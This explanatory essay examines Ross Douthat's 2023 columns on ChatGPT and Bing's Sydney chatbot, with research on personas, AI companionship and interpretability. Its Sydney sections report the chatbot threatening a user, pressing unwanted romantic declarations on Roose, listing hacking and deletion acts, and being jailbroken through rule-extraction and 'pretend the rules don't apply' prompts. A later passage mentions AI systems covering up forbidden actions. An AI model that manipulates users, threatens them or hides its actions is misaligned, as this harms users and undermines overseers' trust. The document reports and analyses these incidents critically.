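# Ross Douthat's 2023 columns on ChatGPT and Bing's Sydney chatbot

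## ChatGPT, Sydney and the columnist who wrote about them

Ross Douthat, an American conservative writer, published three columns about chatbots in the *New York Times* between February and the spring of 2023, treating them as something stranger than a software product. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Both ran on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write and converse.

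The first column is about Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for Bing's chat mode and became the name of a moody character that emerged in long conversations. The column refers to a Times article of 16 February, and other newspapers had syndicated it by 20 February, so it first ran within those few days. One syndicated copy is Jordan News' *Will AI be our dutiful assistant or our unstable muse?* (2023). In it Douthat takes up the economist Tyler Cowen's comparison of Sydney to the "daemon" of Romantic thought, from *From Bing to Sydney* (2023) on Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The second column, "The Return of the Magicians", compares AI with old stories of summoning spirits. It appeared in the Times of 5 March, and Livingston's *New Technologies, Old Attitudes* (2023) answered it the same day. "Fear of an A.I. Pundit" followed later that spring, after an open letter had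 asked for a six-month pause in AI experiments.

### How a language model comes to play a character

Given a string of tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \dots w_n)$. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. It produces a paragraph by repeating these steps.

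A model that predicts text has no character of its own yet, but it can take one on because much of its training text consists of people talking, and a good guess at how someone's speech continues has to sound like that person. A developer who wants a conversation partner can therefore write the opening of a script that describes a helpful assistant, gives a few sample exchanges and leaves the next line to the user. The most likely continuation is then whatever that assistant would reply. A consistent character that the model plays in conversation is called a persona, whether or not there is any experience behind it.

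Companies also shape the persona through a second round of training, which *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes as teaching the model one particular part, the "AI Assistant". Developers may train the model on curated conversations, reward it for the kind of replies human raters prefer, and train it to follow a written specification of how it should behave. They then add instructions for the particular product, which the user normally doesn't see. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the company's safety measures, calls these the "metaprompt". Every time a user wrote to Bing, the model received the new message, the recent conversation, the metaprompt and the top search results, and generated its reply from all four.

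That list explains much of what went wrong. The instructions stay the same length while the conversation grows. Shanahan and colleagues write that the program keeps playing the character it has played in the dialogue so far, and that the dialogue gradually extends or overwrites the short description it started from. A user can steer it into a quite different character, on purpose or without noticing. The training text contains many characters it could play, including rejected lovers and science-fiction computers that attack people to protect themselves.

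Shanahan and colleagues argue that none of the characters a chatbot produces is the model's true voice, so the strange character was not there all along underneath the polite one. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot is asked to pick an object for the player to guess. The chatbot needn't settle on one. It produces answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the player gives up and has the final reply generated again, the "secret" object may change. They think characters work in the same way, with a range of characters fitting the conversation so far and each new line narrowing that range.

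Their paper is conceptual, but experiments have since addressed the same point. Lu and colleagues had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from *consultant* to *leviathan*, and answer the same 240 questions in each. They recorded the models' internal activity and looked for the main direction in which the roles differed. In all three models, it ran from roles like *evaluator* and *reviewer* at one end to bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other, with the default assistant close to the evaluator end. Coding and how-to questions kept the models there, while emotional disclosures and questions pressing a model to reflect on its own workings moved it away over the course of a conversation. When the researchers artificially pushed the activity far in that direction, the models often began to write in a mystical, theatrical style. They conclude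 that the second round of training only "loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona. None of these was Bing's model, so applying the result to Sydney is an inference, but Bing's best-known testers did ask the chatbot about its own nature, which is one of the two triggers the study found.

### From LaMDA to Sydney

A dispute over what is answering in such a chat had already played a part in one engineer losing his job. In June 2022 Google put Blake Lemoine on paid leave, and later fired him, after he said publicly that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, was sentient. According to a report in The Verge quoted by Stratechery (2023), Google said the leave was for breach of confidentiality, because Lemoine had taken his worries to people in government and had found the model a lawyer. He also published a conversation in which he asked the model whether it had experiences it couldn't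 find a close word for, then told it to do its best to describe one. It replied that it felt it was "falling forward into an unknown future that holds great danger". The transcript can't settle the matter in Lemoine's favour, because he had asked for a feeling, and a program that continues conversations plausibly would describe one whether or not it had any.

Microsoft launched the new Bing in preview on 7 February 2023, calling it and the Edge browser "an AI copilot for the web" (Microsoft, 2023). Odd exchanges with the chatbot soon circulated. *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023), a roundup of that week's events, includes one in which a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and wrote, "You have not been a good user."

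Other users had looked for the chatbot's hidden instructions. Kevin Liu revealed the name Sydney, and Marvin von Hagen, a student at the Technical University of Munich, posted the chatbot's rules on Twitter. On 14 February von Hagen reported that its replies now referred to what he had done. They called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", asked him not to try to hack it again, and included the sentence "My rules are more important than not harming you." Bing could search the web as it chatted, so a user's tweets could become part of the text it was continuing.

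Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, then asked Bing about von Hagen and got a quite different opinion. The chatbot wrote that von Hagen seemed "friendly and intelligent" and that it would not seek revenge even if he harmed it. When Thompson told it to pretend that it was Sydney and that the rules did not apply, it wrote several paragraphs on how it might take revenge. They vanished before he could save them, and it refused to repeat them. He started a new session, sympathized with the chatbot about its constraints, and asked what an AI that was its opposite would do to teach Kevin Liu a lesson. It came up with "Venom", a character that might insult Liu, feed him false information or hack him back. It later introduced "Fury", and also "Riley", who claimed to have more freedom than Sydney.

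Thompson spent about two hours on this and called it the most "mind-blowing computer experience" of his life. In his last exchange before writing it up, he referred to Sydney as a girl and refused to apologise. The chatbot told him that he was not a good person and that it would block him from using Bing. He also noticed that Sydney tended to disappear and plain Bing came back whenever he triggered a web search. This would make sense if the persona depended mostly on the recent text of the conversation, since a search filled that text with something else.

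Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the Times, had his own two-hour conversation with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February. The paper published his article and the full transcript on the 16th. Roose first asked about the chatbot's name and rules, then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the mind that holds what a person represses, and asked what Bing's would be like. The chatbot replied that if it had one, it might have thoughts such as "I'm tired of being a chat mode" and "I want to be alive". Roose asked what the shadow self would do. The chatbot wrote a list of destructive acts, which then disappeared, apparently removed by a safety filter. When he asked again, hypothetically, it listed hacking, creating fake accounts, spreading propaganda and wiping Bing's own databases.

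In his article, Roose wrote that the chatbot declared its love "out of nowhere", but the transcript, as Mowshowitz walks through it, shows more of a lead-up. After Roose pressed for worse acts, the chatbot turned hostile and called him manipulative. He went back to easier questions and asked for the names of employees on the project (the chatbot offered Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, which look like placeholders). He then confirmed that he was its friend and asked for a secret it had never told anyone. It replied that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

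So Roose had asked for a confession, but hardly for what followed. He said he was happily married and tried to change the subject, but for much of an hour the chatbot kept returning to it, telling him that he and his wife did not love each other. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave him sensible advice, then asked for his love again. Mowshowitz thinks the shadow-self answers were simply good responses to the prompt, and he seems right about that part of the conversation. The persistence is harder to attribute to the user, and the person who asked about *Avatar* had done nothing to provoke the chatbot. Role-play can account for both, though, because once a story of unwanted love has begun, the other party's protests become part of it, and the most likely next line is more of the same. This makes the behaviour less mysterious, but it is still bad behaviour for a search engine.

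ChatGPT had not become known for anything like this. The writer Gwern, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, guessed that the difference arose because Bing was running a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, which Microsoft had prepared in a hurry with little or none of the human-feedback training that had made ChatGPT bland. Microsoft later confirmed that the model was GPT-4, but Gwern had only inferred the part about the training from the way the replies read.

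### Microsoft shortens the conversations

Microsoft explained the chatbot's behaviour on the evening of 15 February, the night before Roose's article came out, GeekWire reported. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The company said this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model at times reflected the tone in which people addressed it. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most users would never see it.

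Two days later the company capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the change to 17 February. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation and start a new one. Microsoft justified the cap by citing usage data in which most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. The daily limit soon rose to 60 and then, on 24 February, to 100, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Microsoft later called the problem "conversational drift". The cap was a blunt but well-aimed remedy, because it prevented the long conversations in which Sydney had developed, though it left the model itself unchanged.

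### Ross Douthat

Douthat was born in 1979 and came to the Times from *The Atlantic* in April 2009. He grew up Episcopalian, joined Pentecostalism with his family, and became a Catholic at 17. In *The Decadent Society* (2020) he argued that rich countries have settled into stagnation and repetition, a worry he repeated in his first reactions to ChatGPT. In *Believe* (2025) he argued for religious faith. He left the paper in July 2026 to become a correspondent for the CBS programme "60 Minutes", according to *Ross Douthat joins Bari Weiss's revamped '60 Minutes' after spate of firings* (Nover, 2026). He has also had a weekly column at The Free Press since October, according to *Ross Douthat Joins The Free Press as Weekly Columnist* (Katz, 2026).

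Readers of the columns need to know that Douthat thinks spirits probably exist. He explained this view most fully in an interview with Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler, *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think* (2025). "There does seem to be a realm of powers," he said, which Christians would usually describe "in angelic and demonic terms", and he gave a "pretty high probability" to beings of some kind between humans and God. His evidence is testimony from people in very different cultures, who report encounters that vary in detail but are similar in kind. He doesn't believe that fraud, delusion and madness account for them all. Stories of alien abduction remind him of old Irish tales of people carried off by fairies. He allowed that the unconscious mind could explain both, but he found it more straightforward to think that some sort of beings like to toy with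 people.

Cowen objected that no recording of an angel or a demon had ever held up, and that the evidence never seems good enough to convince working scientists. Douthat answered that such beings would have wills of their own, so nobody should expect them to appear on demand in a laboratory, just as nobody can schedule two people to fall in love there. The reply is consistent, but it means that experiments mostly can't test the belief.

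Douthat gave the interview almost two years after the columns, but he already held this outlook when he wrote them. He told Cowen that he would have drawn the parallel between aliens and fairies five or ten years earlier, and in 2017 he had listed "the persistent varieties of supernatural experience" among his reasons for taking religion seriously. So when he compares a chatbot to a summoned spirit, he is comparing it to something he thinks may be real. He did not conclude that Sydney was conscious. Marginal Revolution's *Ross Douthat on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes him writing in the February column that Sydney's behaviour "doesn't make me think that the engineer was right".

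## The February 2023 column: Sydney as muse and mirror

Douthat begins the column by admitting that he found the ChatGPT texts friends and strangers kept posting "profoundly uninteresting", though he could see that the chatbot might demolish the college essay and change many kinds of office work. He wrote that the texts equalled Wikipedia at best, and he mostly noticed the political and cultural biases they revealed. Cowen had been advising his readers on how to read and write with AI. Douthat tried to follow him but felt closer to two writers of fiction, Ted Chiang and Walter Kirn, who thought such a chatbot would make writing less original. In the copy at Jordan News, he calls it a possible "deepener of decadence", decadence being the complaint of his 2020 book. He thought it would help someone draft a will or a letter of complaint but ruin someone who wanted a new thought.

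### Chiang's photocopier and Kirn's parakeet

*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a faulty photocopier. In 2013, workers at a German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. In the copy, all three were labelled 14.13. The copier saved space by storing similar-looking parts of an image only once, and it had stored the three labels as one. This is lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its information. The error was harder to notice because the wrong numbers were printed clearly instead of blurred.

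Chiang then asks the reader to imagine compressing the whole web to fit on a server with one per cent of the necessary space. The program would have to keep statistical regularities instead of the words themselves, so it could give the gist of a page but never an exact quotation. He thinks a language model is much like this. The comparison would explain "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make with confidence, since a program that rebuilds text after discarding 99 per cent of it has to make a lot up. It would also explain why ChatGPT seems to understand its subject, because this kind of compression produces paraphrase, and a student who paraphrases looks cleverer than one who recites.

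A week later, Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) proposed orange juice as a better comparison. It treats everything people have written as one random sample of what they could have written. In this analogy, training removes the randomness, as a factory removes water to make concentrate, and the chatbot adds randomness back when it writes. If that is right, its output is a fresh sample rather than a damaged copy, which leaves more room for surprise than Chiang allowed.

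Chiang also said his analogy would stop applying when models began to write text good enough to train new models on, which he expected to take a major breakthrough. Developers now routinely train on such text after selecting and checking it, so the analogy is now a poor guide to how good models can get. His evidence from arithmetic is also out of date. GPT-3, the model behind the first ChatGPT, got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, but today's leading models don't have this problem.

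Chiang's argument about writing doesn't depend on the photocopier comparison, though. He argues that writers produce a lot of unoriginal work before they produce anything original, and that they learn by choosing words and rearranging sentences. He describes a first draft as an original idea expressed poorly, and says the writer's dissatisfaction with it guides the rewriting. Someone who starts with a chatbot's clear but unoriginal draft doesn't have that dissatisfaction to guide them. Even if a better model supplied a better draft, the writer would still miss the practice.

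Kirn, a novelist and critic, objects to the sound of ChatGPT's prose. In Compact's *Goodbye to the Future*, he compares the chatbot to "the world's most articulate robot parakeet" and complains that it makes too few mistakes. He thinks false notes can be expressive, as when his small son stumbled back from a giant insect in the garden and cried that it was a "jungle bee". He also suspects that people are drawn to the chatbot's caution because it's hard to blame a person for a computer's gaffes. *Is ChatGPT a bit unsporting?*, a reply to the essay, is more relaxed. It draws a comparison with chess, where people stopped being impressed by computers that crush human players and human games became popular again.

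Another passage by Kirn, which MindBlog's *A.I. as a path towards mass lunacy* (2023) reprinted on 15 February, is closer to Douthat's worry about decadence. In Kirn's worst case, chatbots learn from human writing and then from their own output, while the people who rely on them lose their verbal powers and drift into "echoing conformity", so both sources of training text get worse. Kirn says he thinks "dramatically first and scientifically second". The models have improved a great deal since, contrary to his scenario, but the decline he describes in people doesn't depend on the models getting worse and might even be more likely with good ones.

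### The daemon and the reflective glass

Thompson's and Roose's accounts of Sydney ended Douthat's boredom, though he agreed with Thompson that it had a terrible personality for a search engine. He pictured it as a cross between the AI voiced by Scarlett Johansson in *Her* and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Cowen's remark about the daemon was one sentence at the end of a Marginal Revolution post that mostly quoted Thompson. He translated Sydney into his "own frames of reference" and wrote that the eighteenth-century Romantic notion of the daemon "truly has been brought to life". He didn't elaborate, so the theory in the column is Douthat's. In Romantic thought, a daemon is a force that inspires a person, and it may be a separate spirit or a hidden part of the self. Douthat allows for both but builds on the hidden self, "an untamed force within the soul" that drives passion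 and creativity.

This lets him take Sydney seriously without accepting Lemoine's claim that a chatbot was sentient. He argues that an AI personalized to one user could have an apparent self that was only "a reflective glass held up to its human users". It would give back only what was already in them, but "without any simple linearity or predictability", so a user could not foresee what a given remark would bring out. The rest of the column depends on this sentence, which appears in Cowen's excerpt at Marginal Revolution but is missing from the copy syndicated in Springfield.

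Douthat continues that such a muse might be far more helpful to creative work, or far more destructive, than the "dutiful and anti-creative Xeroxer" of Chiang and Kirn. Nobody would go to it for facts. It would get details wrong, invent things and wander into romance and psychoanalysis, "and that would be the point". This is a good answer to Kirn, because Sydney was full of false notes. It answers Chiang only if the writer argues with the muse and still writes the draft, rather than pasting in its pages.

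Two writers' accounts give some support to the idea of the chatbot as muse. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, a novelist describes urging "somewhat deranged narratives" out of ChatGPT and laughing aloud at its mixed metaphors and clichés. The novelist found that chatbots could add style and voice to prose, though people usually fear they will strip them out. The critic Sam Kriss, excerpted in Longreads' *Why Does A.I. Write Like That* (2025), has little good to say about AI prose but remembers that GPT had "a strange, brilliant, impressively deadpan sense of humor". Both enjoyed oddities that a company would normally try to remove from an office assistant. Their pleasure is thin evidence, but it fits the contrast Douthat drew.

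Douthat then turns to his worries, setting aside the danger that AI might destroy the world without dismissing it. Even if all goes well, he thinks most users would inevitably perceive such a creation as a person. The artist with a daemon would be an extreme case. More common would be "pseudofriendship, pseudocompanionship" and "girlfriend experiences", which had already begun to appear. Lemoine's way of seeing a chatbot would become normal, and to resist it you would have to "routinely wrench yourself away". Douthat compares this future to the metaverse, the virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg had so far failed to make popular. He calls it "a wilderness of mirrors" in which a whole civilization could easily get lost.

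### Evidence on companionship and dependence

Researchers have studied whether people who talk to chatbots grow dependent on them and see less of other people, though no study can test the fate of a civilization. In a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Each participant agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being separated from it) and compulsive use.

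By the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could have come from the season or the holidays. People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The link was strongest for dependence, with a regression coefficient of 0.10 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.03 for loneliness on a four-point scale. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more.

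The random assignment gives better evidence about the effect of chatbot type, and these results fit Douthat's picture poorly. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people who typed, even though one would expect the most human-seeming version to create the most attachment. The benefits of voice faded with heavy use. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent. Among heavy users, dependence was associated with impersonal topics, the sort people ask an assistant about. Most participants also seemed able to stop using the chatbot, since they averaged 5.32 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers had asked for, though one averaged almost 28.

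Every group in that trial used a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) instead assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games, for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. Users who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more humanlike than other users. This counts a little against Douthat's claim that nearly everyone would perceive a person, since the impression depended partly on what users wanted.

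Three or four weeks may be too short to catch a slow change. Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). Lonelier people turned to chatbots more, and people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt more isolated. The second finding comes from a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use didn't predict a significant decline on a broader measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory.

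Character.AI, where users chat with fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners, is closer to what Douthat imagined. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 of its users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged at the start tended to stay so, and those with higher engagement at follow-up reported lower well-being. This link ran mainly through in-person time with other people, as more engaged users spent less time with others and people who did so reported lower well-being. Douthat's ending depends on this mechanism, though the effects were small. The order of events is also uncertain because the study measured in-person contact only in the second survey, and people with nobody to see may talk to characters more.

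The same users described their relationship with the chatbots in a few keywords. Of the 331 still using them at follow-up, about 42% described a supportive companion, about 40% a tool or assistant, and fewer than 4% a romantic or intimate partner. Some may have been shy about reporting a romance, but even on this platform pseudofriendship seems to have been much more common than the girlfriend experience.

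*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports experiments in which companion apps relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person did. But Dunn's group found less benefit when it assigned university students to a supportive chatbot, a randomly chosen fellow student or a journal. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, loneliness fell most among those who talked to the other student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The title comes from Dunn, who compares chatbots to chips, which are fine for someone who is starving and has nothing else but shouldn't replace meals. Her group also found that people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it with the real person.

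The findings conflict for isolated people, who have the most to gain or lose. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, linked companionship use to lower loneliness, especially among people with few human ties, but linked emotional dependence on the AI to higher loneliness. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among users with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companions. These are associations in quite different populations, so they can't settle whether a lonely person should try an AI companion.

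### Who makes the glass

Some of this research supports the image of a mirror. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the text chatbot disclosed about as much about "itself" as its users did about themselves, and Microsoft said that Bing's model sometimes reflected the tone of the person addressing it. But Douthat's claim that the mirror shows nothing "that isn't already within us" is true only if "us" means humanity, whose writing the model learned from. If it means the individual user, Sydney is a counterexample, because it declared its love for Roose after he asked for a secret, though he had expressed no love for it.

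Unlike a mirror, a chatbot also behaves in ways a company has chosen. Ethan Mollick wrote that February, in One Useful Thing's *The future, soon*, that Microsoft "gave it a personality". Fang and colleagues created an engaging voice and a neutral one largely by changing the written instructions. Their automated classifiers found empathetic responses in 43% of the engaging voice's messages and 29% of the neutral voice's. The engaging voice also ignored signs that a user was uncomfortable or needed space in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text.

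*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI steered to seek a relationship with one steered to avoid it. People felt better in the moment with the relationship-seeking version, by about 2.5 percentage points, but after a month it had made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health. The psychologist Sherry Turkle objects to a more basic design choice. "Whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception," she argues in The Common Reader's *Artificial Intimacy*. If she is right, users have to wrench themselves away partly because someone built the program to speak in the first person.

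Olson's *Worse than wrong, Microsoft’s ‘Sydney’ is too convincing* put the company at the centre of the problem in February 2023. Like Douthat, she denied that Sydney was sentient but expected people to feel that it was. She noted that many users of the companion app Replika already believed their companions were conscious. She thought the chatbot's capacity to manipulate people emotionally mattered more than its wrong answers. Microsoft had not answered her questions about the model, but she guessed that the company might have caused some of the trouble by tuning it to be friendlier than ChatGPT. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, told her that the people to worry about were children and those who are less stable or easily persuaded.

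Olson's account is more useful for deciding what to do. Douthat leaves the effort to users, who must keep reminding themselves that nobody is there, while Olson wanted Microsoft to consider scaling the product back, perhaps to simple summaries of search results. The studies of companionship did not measure manipulation, so they can't confirm her main fear, but they do show that a chatbot's maker can change its manner. Within days, Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, which was much closer to her remedy than to his.

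## "The Return of the Magicians": AI compared with summoning spirits

The February column was about how a chatbot behaves towards its user. In "The Return of the Magicians", about two weeks later, Douthat turned to the people who build and admire such systems and argued that they want much the same thing as magicians did. Newspapers that syndicated the column cut it in different places. A copy from Houston keeps a passage on C. S. Lewis and more of a quotation from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and one from Hamilton keeps a comparison between AI research and an incantation. Read together, they give roughly this argument:

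1. Enthusiasm for AI, for UFOs and for DMT (a psychedelic drug whose users often report meeting other beings) expresses a single wish, to find or make a nonhuman mind that can help us past our limits.
2. The wish is very old. People have long imagined that they could bind a djinn or create a golem, the clay servant of Jewish legend.
3. Magic and science were once twins, and magic lost because science worked.
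4. When people become frustrated with science, the wish for magic revives.
5. AI is a product of science, but it belongs with the other two because its enthusiasts talk about it in this way, because it reaches its answers by opaque steps, and because hoping that consciousness will appear in a system we don't understand resembles an incantation.
6. So the old stories about summoned powers can tell us what to fear. A power may rebel, but we should also fear its "apparent obedience".

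Douthat asserts the common wish as a fact. He uses the incantation only as a comparison, which doesn't commit him to believing that anything answers the spell. He leaves open whether a real spirit could answer it, though he thinks such beings probably exist. The Aquila Report describes another of his Times columns, in which he warned of dangers for people who regard their experiments with magic as mere "playacting".

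Most of these premises are about people, while the conclusion is about what an AI might do to them. People can want an AI that resembles a summoned spirit and still get an ordinary tool. So even if Douthat is right about what people want, his warning at the end needs separate evidence about how the systems behave.

### Did magic lose?

Lewis called magic and science twins in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought both tried to bend reality to human wishes, whereas the wise men of earlier ages had tried to fit the soul to reality. He meant the comparison as a warning about power, and pointed out that Marlowe's Faustus hardly mentions knowledge and wants "gold and guns and girls" from the devils.

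The claim that magic lost is historically doubtful. Jason Josephson-Storm argues in *The Myth of Disenchantment* (2017) that the familiar story of magic's disappearance is false. First Things' *Myth of Disenchantment*, a review of the book, notes that Newton dabbled in alchemy and that modern elites have always included spiritualists and occultists. Replying to other readers in The New Atlantis, Josephson-Storm wrote that modern thinkers have believed in magic and spirits "throughout history". If he is right, Douthat's idea of a shared impulse gains some support, since Newton pursued both alchemy and science. But there would also be less of a revival to attribute to frustration with science.

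There is some evidence that people close to the AI industry have recently turned towards magic. The New Atlantis' *Rational Magic* describes the rationalists, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wanted above all to prevent a hostile AI from wiping out humanity. By 2018, one of their large meetups included a talk on Tarot, and disillusioned members who called themselves postrationalists were taking up ritual and meditation. Tyler Alterman, a former director at the Centre for Effective Altruism, compared his time there to a "vitamin deficiency". These people were frustrated with a way of life that valued what it could measure, not disappointed in science, and they mostly wanted beauty, friendship and meaning. Few of them seem to have been looking for a nonhuman mind to solve their problems.

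### What Aaronson and Kissinger wrote

Aaronson published *Should GPT exist?* (2023) on his blog on 22 February, while he was working on AI safety at OpenAI, partly on a hidden statistical watermark for AI text. "An alien has awoken," he wrote, but he called it an alien of our own making, a golem, and "more the embodied spirit of all the words on the Internet" than a self with its own goals.

The sentences just before this support Douthat better than the golem does. Aaronson wrote that people had prayed to countless gods, who had "taken their time in answering", and had searched the stars with radio telescopes and found them silent. Now there was a second kind of entity that could hold a conversation. He presented prayer, the search for extraterrestrials and AI as successive attempts to find someone to talk to, which is very nearly Douthat's first premise. But unlike someone who recites a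 spell in the hope that a mind will arrive, Aaronson treated consciousness as optional. He asked whether the AI might one day have feelings, answered "Who knows?", and said that a system that only acted as if it had them would be no less fascinating.

Aaronson also defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what came before the Big Bang. He said his own might be as high as 0.02. An early commenter, Shaked, replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of an AI catastrophe that low and suggested a minimum of about 0.3, so by his own figure Aaronson should refuse the bargain. Aaronson did not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe in the post, and said that he distrusted detailed scenarios, both utopian and apocalyptic.

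Aaronson was arguing against a ban. ChatGPT had a hundred million users and, as far as he knew, had killed nobody. He wanted to reserve the term "dangerous alignment failure" for cases in which a person was harmed or a model helped someone do harm, because he feared that the public would stop listening to people who raised false alarms. He ended by advising everyone to "hold our fire". So Douthat quoted a real enthusiast who did use the language of golems, but Aaronson used it playfully and denied that a powerful AI would necessarily be a genie that saves humanity.

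Douthat also cited Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at MIT. Their Wall Street Journal essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, is better evidence of AI's opacity than of enthusiasm for it. They contrast AI with Enlightenment science, in which people could test and teach each step. AI, they argue, starts with answers whose sources and reasons "remain unknown". They expected the fluency of those answers to create "a kind of magical atmosphere" and thought a seemingly all-knowing instrument might set off a "resurgence in mystic religiosity".

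They meant this as a warning. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology, it supplied only one real title, with the wrong date, and invented the rest. They called for "concerted skepticism" and wondered whether people would learn quickly enough "to challenge rather than obey". They worried that humans might obey AI, which is the reverse of the usual worry about obedience.

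Other people in the field have talked this way for decades. In *A Demon in a Box?*, Chess describes a 1977 AI conference where Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and two colleagues began a history of the field with the automatons of Hephaestus and the golem. They added playfully that several scientists in the field had family traditions of descent from the rabbi who made the Golem of Prague. Elon Musk later compared creating AI to summoning a demon, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to creating a genie. These examples confirm that people talk about AI this way, though a playful remark is weak evidence of belief. Chess also thinks such talk can mislead, because stories about a spirit in a box draw attention away from the institutions that own the box. She reports that some critics see talk of humanlike AI as a way to impress investors. In his argument, Douthat says little about companies,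 although they decide what the supposed spirit is trained to do.

### How opaque the models are

Engineers know the training procedure in detail because they wrote it, but they don't fully understand the trained model, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicts and replies well. Aaronson's golem and the essay's "unknown" processes both refer to the trained model, and research on it has made some progress since 2023.

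One method reads out concepts from the middle of a model's computation. A model processes text in layers, each passing its activity to the next. The method uses Jacobians, tables of derivatives that record how small changes in one layer's activity would change what comes later. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, averaged these tables over many positions in text to get a map for each layer that translates its activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. Noisy tables from some positions had spoiled the average, so they grouped the activity into clusters, made a separate table for each cluster, and learned how much weight to give each table. In practice, the weights mostly discarded the bad clusters. The new map more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented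 the work as preliminary.

Full understanding has proved harder. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) says that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly for a complete account of the mechanisms inside these models, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

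One of Lindsey's reasons is that models are becoming harder to read. Developers have relied on the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems have also tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so investigators increasingly need to know what was happening inside them at the time.

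Opacity is therefore a matter of degree. It can decrease as the tools improve and, at the same time, increase as the models put less into words. It also supports Douthat's argument less than he suggests. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain, and that didn't make prescribing it magic. The comparison with an incantation depends mostly on the hope that a mind will appear, and Aaronson, at least, could do without one.

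### Livingston and First Things object

The sociology blogger Jay Livingston complained that Douthat had forgotten how these stories end. Livingston wrote that deals with nonhumans always turn out badly for the humans, yet Douthat mentioned Dr. Faustus only as an example of how scientist and magician blur together. This misdescribes the column. Douthat does use Faustus that way early on, but he returns to him at the close, and his final point is the danger of the bargain.

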